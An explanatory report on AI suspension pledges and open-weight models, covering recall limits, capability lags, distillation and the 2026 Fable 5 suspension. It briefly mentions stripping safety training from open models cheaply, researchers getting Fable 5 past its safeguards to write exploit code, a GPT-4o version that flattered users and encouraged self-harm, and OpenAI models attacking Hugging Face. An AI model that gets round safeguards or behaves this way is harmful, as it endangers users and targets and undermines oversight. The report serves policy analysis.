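# Open-weight AI models and pledges to suspend AI systems

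## What a suspension pledge covers and why downloaded models fall outside it

An open-weight AI model is one whose trained parameters anyone can download and run. A suspension pledge is a promise by an AI developer to stop running a system that people already use, under conditions stated beforehand. For example, a developer might promise to suspend a model if tests show that it can help someone build a weapon, or if it attacks computers without being told to. Developers that keep their models on their own servers can keep such a promise, and they could make it to one another. Nobody can suspend a published model in the same way, because it still works on every machine that holds a copy. The value of a pledge among closed developers therefore depends partly on open-weight models, which the pledge doesn't cover.

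### Weights and copies

A language model is a large file of numbers, called weights, and a fairly small program that reads it. Training sets the weights, which determine what the model outputs for a given input. Using the finished model is called inference, and anyone who has the file and suitable chips can do it.

The *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), a survey of the evidence with contributions from more than 100 experts, sets out a scale of how much access developers give outsiders to their models. At one end, nobody outside the company can use the model. Further along, people can use it through an app or send it requests from their own software through an interface called an API, and some developers let customers adjust a model through that interface. In all these cases the weights stay with the developer or its chosen hosts, and the model counts as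 closed, as with OpenAI's GPT-5 and Anthropic's Claude 4. A model counts as open-weight when the developer puts the weights up for download, as Meta did with Llama 4 and the Chinese company DeepSeek did with R1.

People often call these models "open source", but the term is usually wrong because developers tend to keep the training code and data to themselves, and Meta attaches restrictive licence terms. The difference hardly matters for a suspension, because either way other people already have the file on their disks. A locally hosted copy, which runs on its user's own hardware, works without an internet connection or any contact with the developer.

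Anyone who has the weights can also change them. Fine-tuning trains the model further on a smaller set of examples to specialise it or alter its behaviour. Quantization stores the weights at lower numerical precision, which makes the file smaller and lets the model run on cheaper hardware, usually with some loss of quality. Distillation instead trains another model on the original's outputs, which passes on some of the original's abilities without anyone copying its weights. Models derived from a closed model can therefore also exist outside its developer's servers.

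### What counts as a suspension

A usable suspension pledge has to specify which systems it covers, what event triggers it, who decides that the event has happened, and when the systems can be restored. Under a reciprocal pledge, each party suspends only if the others do too. The appeal is mostly commercial, since a company that switches off its best model alone may lose customers to competitors. The same worry applies to milder kinds of restraint. Axios, in *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026), reported growing agreement among American AI leaders that progress might soon have to slow, along with a belief that no single laboratory could risk slowing down alone.

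Downloadable models are a particular problem for the reciprocal condition. Suppose four companies agree to switch off their models if every comparable system is also switched off. If a downloadable model counts as a comparable system, the condition can never be met, and the companies never have to act. If it does not count, the pledge can take effect, but some of the users the four companies turn away will switch to a downloaded model. Tech Trenches, a critical blog, made a similar complaint in *Same Song, New Ticker* about Anthropic's June 2026 promise to slow down if every rival did the same, calling it "a pledge that never has to be kept, because one of them never will." That complaint was about an unwilling competitor, but a competitor whose model has already been downloaded could be willing to comply and still be unable to.

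A suspension takes away an AI system already in use, at short notice, and ends if the developer resolves the danger. Most of the restraints AI companies have announced so far are of other kinds, which are easy to confuse with suspension. A training pause delays the next model but leaves every deployed model in service. Withholding a release keeps a finished model from the public, so no outside customer loses a tool they relied on. Retiring an old model does end a running service, but the company picks a date that suits it, normally has a successor ready, and does not intend to bring the old model back.

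Open-weight developers such as Meta or DeepSeek could join a training pause, or hold back a release, on the same terms as a closed developer, because the weights have not yet left the company. The two kinds of developer differ only in what they can do about models already in circulation.

### What a host can do, and what it loses

Toh and Jain (2026), in *A Multi-Tiered AI Accessibility Model (MAIAM)*, write that a developer who hosts a model can monitor its use, investigate anything that seems strange or abusive, cap the number of requests, cut off a customer, improve the safeguards or withdraw the model. They write that the developer loses all these powers over a downloaded copy. Zhang (2026), in *Toward a Threat Actor Profiling Taxonomy for Pre-Release Risk Management*, also places the break between hosted and downloadable models. The two papers agree because all these powers depend on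 requests passing through machines operated by the developer or a host under contract to it.

A suspension pledge depends on monitoring, which supplies much of the evidence that would trigger a suspension. A company hosting a model can see prompts and answers, look for patterns across accounts and ask customers who they are. A copy running on a user's own hardware sends nothing back to the developer. Casper, O'Brien and colleagues (2026) note in *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* that researchers struggle to establish even how far open-weight models have spread and what people do with them. The developer of an open-weight model may therefore be unable to suspend it, and may also be late to learn that it should.

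Patching also fails for open-weight models, though less obviously. When a closed developer finds a flaw, it changes the model or its filters once, and every user gets the change. The developer of an open-weight model can publish a corrected version but, as Bengio and colleagues point out, cannot guarantee that anyone will adopt it. The original model's safeguards may not stay in place either. Filters that screen inputs and outputs are separate programs, and Casper and colleagues describe them as trivial for anyone running the model to disable. Safety training is inside the weights, but removing it is only slightly harder. Toh and Jain cite an experiment in which researchers undid the safety training of Llama 2-Chat 70B, an earlier Meta model, for under $200 of computing.

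A host can limit use of a model by capping how many requests a customer sends or reserving some abilities for vetted users, and it can revoke access by closing an account. None of these controls applies to a person running a downloaded copy, whose use is limited only by their hardware.

The remaining power, and the one a suspension pledge covers, is shutting a model down. Casper and colleagues contrast two OpenAI models. In April 2025, OpenAI updated GPT-4o, the closed model then used in ChatGPT. Outside evaluators found that the new version flattered users excessively and encouraged self-harm, and OpenAI restored the previous version. Later that year, OpenAI released gpt-oss-120b, an open-weight model that is now downloaded over three million times a month from Hugging Face, the main public repository for such models. If someone had found a similar fault in it, OpenAI could not have withdrawn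 the copies people had already downloaded.

OpenAI replaced the faulty GPT-4o with an older version, so its users never went without a model. The case shows that a company can withdraw a model, but it offers little evidence of what the company would endure if it suspended service for a month. The figure of three million downloads gives a sense of scale, but not a count of the running copies a recall would have to reach, because one user may download the file many times and one download may end up on many machines.

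Hugging Face and GitHub, another large site for sharing code and files, can take a model down, which Bengio and colleagues consider a significant barrier to casual malicious users. Motivated users can still find a copy that somebody has stored or posted elsewhere. Removing a model therefore slows new copying but does not affect copies that are already running.

The powers to monitor, limit and shut off an open-weight model pass to whoever runs each copy. A cloud company that offers the model to its customers can do all three with its own service, just as OpenAI can with GPT-5, and a hospital that runs a copy on its own servers can shut it down. The developer can no longer do this for all copies at once. Licence terms or recall law might oblige some of these hosts to act, but the developer still could not shut down their copies itself.

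A suspension pledge covers a closed model only as long as nobody steals its weights. As of December 2025, Bengio and colleagues knew of no confirmed, publicly documented theft of model weights, but they judged that security across the industry might not hold against sophisticated attackers. A stolen model would be in the same position as a published one, except that its developer might not know who had it.

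### What developers have promised or done

By the end of 2026 there was plenty of talk about slowing down, and some action. Very little of it concerned systems in use.

The broadest statement is a July 2026 letter titled "Pacing the Frontier". According to The Next Web's *1,134 AI insiders just asked Washington for a way to slow AI*, 1,134 employees of leading AI companies had signed it at launch, including chief executives and chief scientists. The signatories ask the US government to support an international effort to develop technical and governance tools for pacing automated AI development, the use of AI to build better AI. They argue that every company and country is under intense pressure not to slow down unilaterally, and that the tools for slowing down together do not yet exist, according to the text reproduced in *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter* by the blogger thezvi. They do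 not call for a stop or a pause, as The Decoder notes in *Frontier AI developers urge international coordination to pace automated research*. The letter is about future development, so a deployed model could keep running unchanged even if the US government granted every request in it.

OpenAI went further in August, when it paused work on some of its models. Siegler (2026) wrote in *Pushing or Pacing or Pulling Back From the AI Frontier?* that the company was also withholding these models from release while it worked through possible misalignment (behaviour that departs from what the developer intended). Anthropic had earlier withheld its Mythos model from February to June, according to a statement by its chief executive, Dario Amodei, relayed by Tech Trenches.

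In September, Amodei (2026) proposed in *We Must Pace the Frontier* that companies give outside evaluators the kind of access employees have, that companies in democratic countries coordinate on safety standards and on limits to the rate of unchecked progress, and that governments then seek agreement with authoritarian states. Anthropic immediately committed only to giving evaluators access. Amodei wrote that pacing "does not mean halting model training", and he expected some forms of coordination between companies to need government help because of legal obstacles. Outlook India, in *Anthropic CEO Calls For AI Industry To Slow Down, Proposes Three-Step Plan*, reported that OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said his company would take in evaluators too, and that Elon Musk suggested companies could withhold new capabilities from the public even if research did not slow. Evaluators could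 help verify a suspension. Customers would notice at once if a public service stopped answering, but only someone inside the company could confirm that its own staff had also stopped using the model. Evaluators could not confirm this for a downloaded model, because they cannot be placed with everyone who has a copy.

The most concrete measures came on 30 November. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) called stopping or pausing AI development infeasible and undesirable, but argued for slowing it. Anthropic postponed pretraining for its next model, the long first stage in which a model acquires its basic abilities, from November to January 2027. It wanted the time to protect its weights better and improve alignment. *OpenAI and Anthropic Call for a Slowdown in AI Development* (UA.News, 2026) quotes Amodei as saying that no safety incident caused the delay. Anthropic continued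 smaller research runs and kept offering its products. Tech Trenches points out that it had released new versions of its Fable and Mythos models on 9 November. Tech Trenches also objects that nobody outside the company ever saw the original start date. This objection is fair and applies to training pauses in general.

One of the November measures does apply to a finished model. For 14 days after training a model that advances the state of the art, Anthropic will not use it for research meant to make later models more capable. Security and safety research may continue. The measure restricts only one of Anthropic's own uses of the model and does not require the company to switch it off.

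Amodei has also called for something closer to suspension, but as a government power. In June he wrote that authorities should have the release of a dangerous model "blocked or reversed" (Axios, *Anthropic CEO says government should block dangerous AI*, 2026). His November principles would let officials halt a model's training, internal use or public availability (Mynavi News, *Anthropic、次期AIモデルの事前学習を6週間以上延期 CEOが規制の5原則を提唱*, 2026). Anthropic has already suspended models to comply with the law, taking Fable 5 and Mythos 5 out of service for several weeks in 2026 because of export controls (Fortune, 2026), but no competitor promised to do the same.

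No formal mutual pledge to switch off deployed systems appears to exist. Siegler wrote on 19 August 2026 that there were no formal agreements to pause or slow down AI. Anthropic has made commitments since then, and Altman has offered to match the one on evaluators, but none of these is a promise to suspend systems. The voluntary White House Accord on Super Intelligence, from September, is the closest to a joint undertaking, but Amodei cites it for supporting measures like embedded evaluators.

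A reciprocal suspension pledge is therefore still a proposal, and its drafters would have to decide how to treat models that no signatory can turn off. That decision depends partly on what a pledge among closed developers would achieve while open-weight models kept running, and on whether anyone's pledge could cover downloaded copies, modified versions and models built from them.

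## When an open-weight model is comparable to a suspended one

Companies that promise to suspend a model only if every comparable system is also suspended need to define "comparable". An open-weight model could count as comparable in at least three ways. It could match the suspended model's average score across many benchmarks, which are fixed sets of test problems. It could be able to do the particular task that caused the alarm, such as breaking into a corporate network. Or it could be useful and affordable enough for the suspended model's customers to switch to it.

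A model can be comparable under one of these definitions and fall well short under another, and each definition suits a different purpose. Average scores are the easiest to track over time, so they help most in predicting when open models will reach a given level. Performance on the alarming task matters most for safety, and usefulness determines how many customers a suspending company loses.

### How one model gives different answers

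The Chinese company Moonshot AI announced Kimi K3 on 16 July 2026 and released its weights for download soon afterwards. On average, it performed nearly as well as the best closed models. According to Business Standard's *China's Moonshot launches world's largest open AI model, nears US rivals*, the testing company Vals AI ranked K3 second overall, behind Anthropic's Fable 5 and ahead of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. Artificial Analysis, which publishes a widely used index of model performance, considered it comparable to GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8.

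K3 did much worse at hacking. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) and the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), both government bodies, tested it together in July. Their preliminary assessment (UK AISI / CAISI, 2026) used ExploitBench, a set of 41 recent vulnerabilities in the software Chrome uses to run JavaScript. Models score higher the further they progress from triggering a crash towards taking control of the program. K3 scored 32%, while the leading US models averaged 76.2%, according to The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin*. The leading models achieved arbitrary code execution, which lets an attacker hijack the target, in an average of 20 of the 41 tasks, while K3 did not achieve it in any.

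The institutes also ran K3 on "The Last Ones", a simulated 32-step attack on a corporate network that would take a human expert roughly 20 hours. K3 reached step 17 on average, compared with 28.5 for the leading US models. But it completed the attack in one of its ten attempts, while the strongest closed models did so in six or seven.

The answer therefore depends on how the drafters word the alarming task. In these tests, K3 could not write a complete browser exploit, but it could take over a small, weakly defended network without help, although unreliably. An attacker can also try more than once, and with a one-in-ten chance each time, at least one of ten independent attempts would succeed about 65% of the time. This probably overstates the attacker's chances, since the estimate rests on one success in ten runs and the simulation has no defenders who might notice a failed attempt.

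Drafters would also have to choose which version of the closed model to compare. The institutes measured the US models' maximum capabilities by switching off their outer safeguards, which are on in the public versions. K3's safeguards did not stop it from attempting exploits or attacks. For someone without special access, K3 might have been more useful for hacking than a closed model that scores twice as high.

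K3 would probably have been good enough for many paying customers. In *Are Open Models Catching Up?*, Cloutier, Kan and colleagues (2026) wrote that K3 and GLM-5.3, an open-weight model from the Chinese company Z.ai, could do many of the coding and agent tasks behind Anthropic's revenue growth. (In an agent task, the model works through many steps using software tools.) Users also don't always need the best model. The Next Web reported in *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn’t* that Hugging Face used the older GLM-5.2 to help defend itself when OpenAI's models attacked it in July.

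Open models are often cheaper too, but the price per token, the fragment of text that models read and write, can mislead. Artificial Analysis' *Kimi K3.1 Pro* lists K3's successor at $2 per million input tokens and $10 per million output tokens, about the median for its class, but the model used 150 million output tokens to complete the index's tests, compared with a median of 87 million. Those prices are also for a model hosted by a company. K3 and its successor have 2.8 trillion parameters each, so few users could run either on hardware they already own.

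K3's successor, K3.1 Pro, changed the comparison about three months later. It scored 55 on Artificial Analysis' index, 11 points above K3 and fourth overall, according to China Daily's *Moonshot AI launches upgraded Kimi model* (2026). On Terminal-Bench 4.0, a test of practical computing tasks, Moonshot reported 65.7%, against 66.4% for Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 and 58.2% for OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra. K3 had scored 13%, according to kv.by's *Moonshot AI выпустила ИИ-модель Kimi K3.1 Pro*.

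Its hacking ability rose sharply as well. On Moonshot's internal test of finding and exploiting recent vulnerabilities, K3 solved 33.3% of the tasks and K3.1 Pro solved 81.0%, even though Moonshot had removed cybersecurity material from parts of K3.1 Pro's training. A version trained with that material solved 90.5%. These are the company's own figures, and Maier (2026) pointed out in *Kimi K3.1 Pro* that nobody outside Moonshot could check its launch claims until the weights were available. The weights came out in early November (TechNode, *Moonshot AI releases Kimi K3.1 Pro model weights*, 2026). The reported results include no closed model's score on the exploit test, so they don't show that K3.1 Pro matches the best closed models at hacking.

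### How far open models trail closed ones

The best-known estimate of the capability lag comes from Epoch AI, a research organisation that combines many benchmarks into one scale, the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI). For each day from 1 January to 28 May 2026, Epoch took the best open-weight model then available and looked for the most recent date on which the leading model was not significantly better. The time between the two dates averaged four months. Epoch had found an average of three months for the period from January 2023 to October 2025.

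"Not significantly better" is a generous standard. ECI scores are estimates, so Epoch recalculated them on many random resamples of the benchmark results. It counted an open model as caught up if the model beat the older leader in at least 5% of the resamples. When Epoch required the open model's main estimate to be strictly higher, the lag grew to six months. The average gap in scores was 8 points, with a 90% confidence interval of 7 to 11. That is about the difference between GPT-5 (August 2025) and GPT-5.5 (April 2026).

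Even the six-month figure may be too low. Epoch notes that open models tend to do worse on private benchmarks, plausibly because their developers focus more on the public ones. It also notes that closed laboratories do not always release their most capable models. *How far behind are open models*, an analysis on the forum LessWrong, found that public benchmarks understate the gap by almost a factor of two. Some of that difference may come from the testing, because testers often run Chinese open models through outside hosts to keep their questions secret, and those hosts may serve degraded versions.

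For hacking, the most detailed comparison is AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, from July 2026. AISI gave each model five attempts at 70 tasks that test specific skills, and also ran the models on simulated networks. GLM-5.2, from June 2026, matched Claude Opus 4.6, from February 2026, on the skill tasks, but only matched Opus 4.5, from November 2025, on the simulated networks. DeepSeek V4-Pro trailed by five months on the skill tasks and did worse on the networks. AISI put the overall lag at 4 to 7 months, down from 6 to 10 months for most of 2025.

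AISI warned against drawing conclusions about other capabilities from these results. It also said the results could not be used to predict whether open models would repeat the jump that two closed models, Anthropic's Mythos Preview and OpenAI's GPT-5.5, had made in April. K3's results, which the institutes published in late July, justified the second warning. K3 beat GLM-5.2, which scored 24% on ExploitBench, but was still far below the leading closed models.

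The lag for one model also varies with the test. Digital Watch's *DeepSeek V4 trails US frontier by eight months, according to CAISI evaluation* reports that CAISI put DeepSeek V4 Pro about eight months behind the US frontier on its aggregate measure. AISI found a lag three months shorter on its hacking tasks.

Newer figures do not show the lag shrinking steadily. In September 2026, Epoch AI found a lag of about seven months on a test of reasoning about photographs of IKEA furniture assembly. *Open-weight models*, Epoch's running list of its findings, includes an October estimate that GLM-5.3 trailed closed models in hacking by 6 to 7 months. An open model can be dangerous even when it is months behind. Later in October, Epoch reported that GLM-5.3 could turn public Firefox security fixes that had not yet reached users into working one-click exploits for about $1,000 each. If a pledge is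 triggered by the ability to do a dangerous task, an open model may meet that condition while still well behind the leaders.

A model that is only a few months behind can also be much less capable. *How far behind is open-source AI?* (yaroslavvb, 2026) defined the lag as the time since a closed model first reached the same score on Artificial Analysis' index. By that measure, GLM-5.2 was only 3.4 months behind in June, because its score of 51 matched GPT-5.4's. The best closed model at the time, Fable 5, scored 60.

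In October, K3.1 Pro was 3 points below the top closed model on Artificial Analysis' index. By 4 December it trailed the top closed models by 11 to 12 points, even though it had reached the level of an earlier US model within 93 days on a separate index, according to EconoTimes' *Moonshot AI’s Kimi K3.1 Pro Reached a Proprietary U.S. Model Level* (2026). Anthropic had released new versions of Fable and Mythos in the meantime, which probably explains part of the change. Artificial Analysis also sometimes revises its index, so scores from different months may not be on the same scale. A pledge should therefore name a specific model or score as its standard rather than refer to "the frontier", which can move a long way in six weeks.

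### What would be left after a full suspension

Suppose every closed developer had suspended all its models in September 2026. GPT-6 Astra, which OpenAI released that month, scored 167 on the ECI. Epoch AI estimates that the top score has grown by 14 points a year since September 2024. The rise from GPT-5's 150 in August 2025 to Astra's 167 works out at about 16 points a year. At those rates, four months of progress is worth about 5 points:

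14 × 4/12 ≈ 4.7 and 16 × 4/12 ≈ 5.3

On this estimate, the best open model would have scored about 162. Users who switched to it would have had a model about as capable as the best closed models of roughly four months earlier, in late April or early May 2026.

The measured scores suggest a slightly larger loss. No model in Epoch's May table reached 162. The best closed model, GPT-5.5 Pro, released on 23 April, scored 159.35. Subtracting the measured 8-point gap from 167 gives 159, almost exactly GPT-5.5 Pro's score. April 2026 is therefore a fair description, but the two methods agree on the date only because closed models improved unusually fast over the summer, gaining nearly 8 points in a little over four months.

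We can also start from an open model. The best one in Epoch's table, Moonshot's Kimi K2.6, scored 151.6 on its release in April. If open models had then improved by 14 to 16 points a year, the best would have reached about 157 by early September, 10 points below Astra. Closed models were at that level in February and March. This estimate is quite uncertain, since Epoch's 90% interval for K2.6 alone runs from 148 to 159, and Epoch revises its scores slightly between editions. We can reasonably conclude that a full suspension in September would have set users back by four to seven months of progress, as measured by average scores.

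Those averages are a poor guide to performance on the task that caused the alarm. K3, Moonshot's newest model in September, had failed to produce a complete exploit on ExploitBench two months earlier, while GLM-5.3 could produce exploits for Firefox. Anyone who wanted to know what dangers remained would have had to test each model directly.

### How long open models would take to catch up

The set-back shrinks if open developers keep working while closed models are off. Let L be the lag at the start of the suspension, g the rate at which the closed frontier was improving before it, and g′ the rate at which open models improve during it. Open models start gL points behind the suspended models, and they close that gap at g′ points a year. The catch-up time is therefore

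t = gL / g′

If open models improve as fast as the closed frontier did (g′ = g), the catch-up time equals the lag, so with a four-month lag they match the suspended models after four months. If they improve at half that rate (g′ = g/2), they need eight months. The table applies the formula to the main estimates of the lag.

| Estimate of the lag | Lag | Catch-up if g′ = g | Catch-up if g′ = g/2 |
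|---|---|---|---|
| Epoch AI, average scores, generous standard | 4 months | 4 months | 8 months |
| Epoch AI, average scores, strict standard | 6 months | 6 months | 12 months |
| AISI, hacking, GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4-Pro | 4–7 months | 4–7 months | 8–14 months |
| Epoch AI, hacking, GLM-5.3 | 6–7 months | 6–7 months | 12–14 months |

The calculation can also start from the gap in points instead of a lag. Open models that improve by 14 points a year need almost seven months to close an 8-point gap, or nearly 14 months if they improve half as fast. These results agree better with Epoch's strict standard than with its headline figure of four months, which makes sense because the strict standard is closer to what people mean by equal scores.

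The formula assumes that the suspended models stay as they were. A suspension pledge does not stop its signatories from training, so closed developers might return with much better models than the ones they switched off. Open models could then match the suspended models and still be behind the new closed models when the suspension ended.

The table also assumes smooth progress, which is reasonable for an average over many benchmarks but often wrong for a single skill. K3 scored 33.3% on Moonshot's exploit test in July, and its successor scored 81.0% in October. If that test had been the standard, an open model could have gone from clearly incapable to capable in a single release. A company planning a six-month suspension could not safely infer from the table that open models would lack a dangerous skill for the first four months.

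### Whether open progress depends on closed models

The hardest part to estimate is g′, because some open developers may be distilling the models that a suspension would switch off. Once a closed model is off, it produces no more answers for them to train on. If distillation accounts for a share d of open models' progress, and nothing replaces it, then g′ = (1 − d)g and the catch-up time is L/(1 − d). A four-month catch-up would take a little over five months if d were one quarter, and eight months if d were one half.

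Nobody outside the companies knows how much of a model's ability comes from training on another model's answers. In February 2026, Anthropic alleged that competitors had used about 24,000 fake accounts to collect answers from Claude. Michael Kratsios, the US president's science adviser, later accused Moonshot of training K3 on the best outputs of Fable. If these allegations are true, some developers thought Claude's answers were worth considerable effort to collect. But the number of accounts does not show how much the answers improved anyone's model.

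K3's uneven results offer some indirect support for the claim that it was distilled from Claude. The Decoder pointed out that Anthropic's filters block advanced requests about attacking computers, so a collection of Claude's answers would contain few answers to such requests. A model trained on those answers could do well at general knowledge and programming but badly at writing exploits, as K3 did. K3 was also behind in mathematics, which The Decoder's *Moonshot AI releases Kimi K3 open weights and infrastructure* treated as another possible sign of distillation. The same article noted that American supporters of open weights increasingly regard distillation as legitimate.

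However, a developer that concentrates on popular benchmarks would show the same pattern of good results on those and weaker ones elsewhere, even if it hadn't used anyone's outputs. The timing also limits what Fable could have contributed. The US government forced Anthropic to withdraw Fable about a month before K3's launch, so Moonshot would have had little time to collect its answers and could have used them only late in training.

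K3.1 Pro is better evidence against a strong dependence, at least for hacking. If K3 was weak at exploits because Claude would not demonstrate them, K3.1 Pro should have had the same weakness, but its score on Moonshot's test was more than double K3's. Moonshot attributed the improvement to cybersecurity material in the training data and to related tasks in reinforcement learning, which trains a model by rewarding successful attempts. An exploit either works or fails, so a developer can train on such tasks without a closed model to supply the answers. The figures and the explanation come from Moonshot, so outside tests of the published weights would be stronger evidence.

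Moonshot and Z.ai have also published a good deal about how they made their models. Moonshot AI's *Kimi K3 Tech Blog* describes two components that the company designed for K3's architecture. Moonshot said these and other improvements made training about 2.5 times as efficient as it was for the previous model, according to *Kimi K3 reveals how a giant frontier AI model works*. Distilling another model's answers would not give a company a more efficient architecture. Interconnects' *GLM-5.3* (2026) argues that the simplest explanation for GLM-5.3 is that Z.ai, which has developed the GLM series since 2021, is very good at its work.

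noze's *GLM-5.3* (2026) quotes Z.ai as saying that GLM-5.3 has the same base model as GLM-5.2 and that "every gain comes from post-training", the training that follows the long first stage. This claim is compatible with both independent progress and distillation, because developers can use both reinforcement learning and another model's answers in post-training.

The closest thing to a test of a suspension came in 2026, when American laboratories restricted access to their best models. *Čínské překvapení*, an article in the Czech newspaper Hospodářské noviny, observed that Chinese models kept improving anyway, and cited K3.1 Pro. The restriction was much milder than a suspension, because other strong closed models were still on sale. Even so, if open developers had needed constant access to the very best models, their progress should have slowed noticeably. Instead, K3.1 Pro gained 11 points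 on Artificial Analysis' index in about three months.

A full suspension would probably slow open developers somewhat, but not at once. They could continue to train on any answers they had already collected. They could also distil from one another's models, although this would not take them beyond the best open model. The slowdown would grow as the stored answers became less useful. For the first few months, g′ is therefore likely to be nearer to g than to g/2. It could even exceed g for a while if open developers spent the income from new customers on more computing.

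## What closed developers lose to open models when they suspend

When a closed developer suspends a model, some of its customers will take their work elsewhere. Displacement is the share of the suspended model's use that moves to models still running.

Displacement to open models resembles what climate economists call leakage. If a group of countries agrees to cut emissions, some factories may move to countries outside the agreement and pollute there. Economists measure leakage as the rise in emissions outside the agreement divided by the cut inside it. If the members cut 100 tonnes and emissions elsewhere rise by 20 tonnes as a result, the leakage rate is 20%. Likewise, if customers sent a model 100 requests a day before its suspension and now send 20 of those to open models, displacement is 20%.

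Leakage also works through prices. When the members of a climate agreement burn less oil, the world price falls and other countries burn more. A suspension could similarly lower the price of computing. The chips that ran the suspended models would stand idle unless their owners used them for training, so cloud companies might rent them out cheaply to people who run open models.

However, moving a factory takes years, while a firm that already has an account with a company that hosts open models may be able to switch within a day. Countries can also remove some of the advantage of moving a factory by taxing imports according to the emissions from making them, but they cannot put a tariff on a model file that a customer has already downloaded.

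What a developer loses depends on where its customers go. If they fall back on its own older models, it keeps them and much of their spending. If they move to another company in the pledge, it loses them to a direct competitor, which is the loss that a reciprocal pledge is meant to prevent. Customers who move to open models are also lost, and the pledge does nothing about that. Some use will simply stop. This costs the developer revenue during the suspension, but a customer who has not found a new supplier will probably come back. (Customers could also move to a closed developer outside the pledge, which at least could still join.)

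### The suspension of Fable 5

The closest real case is the withdrawal of two Anthropic models in June 2026. Anthropic released Fable 5 and Mythos 5 on 9 June. Both used the same underlying model. Fable 5 had strong safeguards for general use, while Mythos 5 had fewer and went only to selected partners working on cyber defence.

Three days later, at 5:21 pm Eastern time, Anthropic received an export control directive from the US government. According to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), the order barred all foreign nationals from both models, including those in the United States and on Anthropic's own staff. Anthropic had no reliable way to check users' nationality in real time, so it switched both models off for everyone. By 9:59 pm, software that called either model received an error message pointing to the older Opus 4.8, according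 to the newsletter *Grounded*. Anthropic's other models kept running.

The government acted after learning that Amazon researchers had found a way around Fable 5's safeguards. They had prompted the model to identify software vulnerabilities, and in one case it wrote code showing how to exploit one. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) says that several less capable models could find the same vulnerabilities. One of them, Moonshot's open-weight model Kimi K2.7, also reproduced the exploit code. If Anthropic's tests are right, the government removed a closed model for something a downloadable model could also do. Anthropic had an interest in that result, but it named the models, so others could repeat the comparison.

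On 26 June, the government let Anthropic restore Mythos 5 to a set of US organisations. It lifted the controls on 30 June, and Fable 5 returned worldwide on 1 July, after about 18 days. Anthropic had trained a new filter that blocked the reported technique in over 99% of cases, but it also blocked harmless coding requests more often. *Fable's Return and Fallout* reports that within days some users complained that the model had become worse. Bove (2026), in *Anthropic's AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff*, described the settlement as "a fragile truce", so customers also had reason to wonder whether the model would disappear again.

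### Where Fable's users went

The published usage figures show only how larger groups of customers divided their use or spending, usually by month. None of them track individual Fable users after 12 June.

The figures that look most like a move to open models come from Vercel, a company whose AI Gateway passes requests from customers' applications to many different models. Vercel's *AI Gateway Production Index* (2026) reports that open-weight models handled 29% of the gateway's tokens in June, up from 11% in April. But Fable's users can't explain most of this rise. After four days, Fable was receiving 22 requests for every 100 that went to Opus 4.8. It therefore had at most 22/122, or 18%, of Anthropic's requests, even if nobody used any other Anthropic model. Anthropic's models handled 32% of the gateway's tokens in June. If Fable's requests were of average length, its share of all traffic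 was at most about 6%:

22/122 × 32% ≈ 6%

The open-weight share rose by 18 percentage points, so Fable's users would account for only a third of the rise even if all of them had switched to an open model. Another likely cause is Z.ai's GLM-5.2, which became available on the gateway on 16 June at about a fifth of Opus 4.8's price. Its daily volume grew about fiftyfold by the end of the month. Some of that growth may have come from Fable users who had lost access, but a cheap and capable new model would have attracted customers anyway.

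Spending on the gateway changed much less. Open-weight models accounted for under 4% of spending in June, but 29% of tokens. Anthropic's share of spending fell from 65% in May to 61% in June, while OpenAI's rose from 13.3% to 16.1%. Some customers may have replaced Fable with another closed model, but Anthropic's June share was similar to its April share, so the fall could be ordinary variation.

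Ramp, which provides payment cards to businesses, has data on a broader group of companies. Its *Our latest data on China vs. the American AI Labs* (2026) found that the share of US businesses paying Anthropic rose by 1.4 percentage points in June, to 42.4%. Ramp has no direct count of open-model users, so it counts firms that pay for model-serving platforms, which offer hundreds of models, many of them open. These firms' share of businesses that spent money on AI rose from 4.5% in January to 5.8% in June, an average of about 0.26 points a month. It then reached 6.1% in July (Ramp, *Cracks in the AI Thesis*, 2026) and 6.4% in August (Ramp, *Cracks in the AI Thesis Part 2*, 2026). The share therefore grew about as fast after the suspension as before it.

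Ramp's adoption figures would miss some shifts from closed to open models, because they count only whether a firm pays a supplier. A company that moved half its work from Anthropic to an open model would still appear as an Anthropic customer. Of the firms using model-serving platforms in June, 93.2% also paid Anthropic, so they could have shifted work between suppliers without opening or closing an account.

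Open models had a much larger share on OpenRouter, another service that passes requests to many models. *OSS models decisively overtook Proprietary models in market share* (2026) tracked the ten largest laboratories there and found that closed models had 60% of tokens in March, while open models had 60% by mid-June. A separate count by the investor Tunguz gives open models 69.1%. Most of the shift happened before Anthropic switched Fable off, so the suspension can't have caused most of it. OpenRouter's users chose a service that makes it easy to change models, so they are probably quicker to switch than most businesses.

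Customers have reported frustration but little switching. In Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic’s AI Model Suspension Vexes Its Cyber, Tech Customers* (2026), the security consultant Camille Stewart Gloster said that many companies with access to Mythos had been using it to find vulnerabilities and test their defences, and that the suspension would cut this work short. More than a hundred technology and security executives asked the government to lift its ban, arguing that it had taken the best models away from defenders. These accounts suggest that some use stopped, at least for a while. Gloster also warned that broad restrictions could push people towards less transparent workarounds, but this was a prediction.

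A later 24tv.ua report, *Користувачі масово відмовляються від найкращих продуктів Anthropic на користь дешевих аналогів*, says that businesses were keeping Fable for their hardest tasks and sending routine work to older Anthropic models or Chinese open ones. But it gives price as the reason and describes behaviour after Fable had returned. Ramp's August analysis found that open or Chinese models did not cause the weaker spending on AI that month.

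Most of Fable's users most likely switched to Opus 4.8. Many had presumably been using it until three days earlier, and Anthropic's error messages directed them back to it. Fable was also less essential than its test scores would suggest. Even in July, when it was available again, it accounted for only 6% of the tokens that businesses in Ramp's sample bought from Anthropic and 11.4% of their spending on those tokens. A different Ramp breakdown, reported by Willison (2026), put Fable at 8% of spending on Anthropic and Opus 4.8 at 28%.

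### Why the case is weak evidence about a pledge

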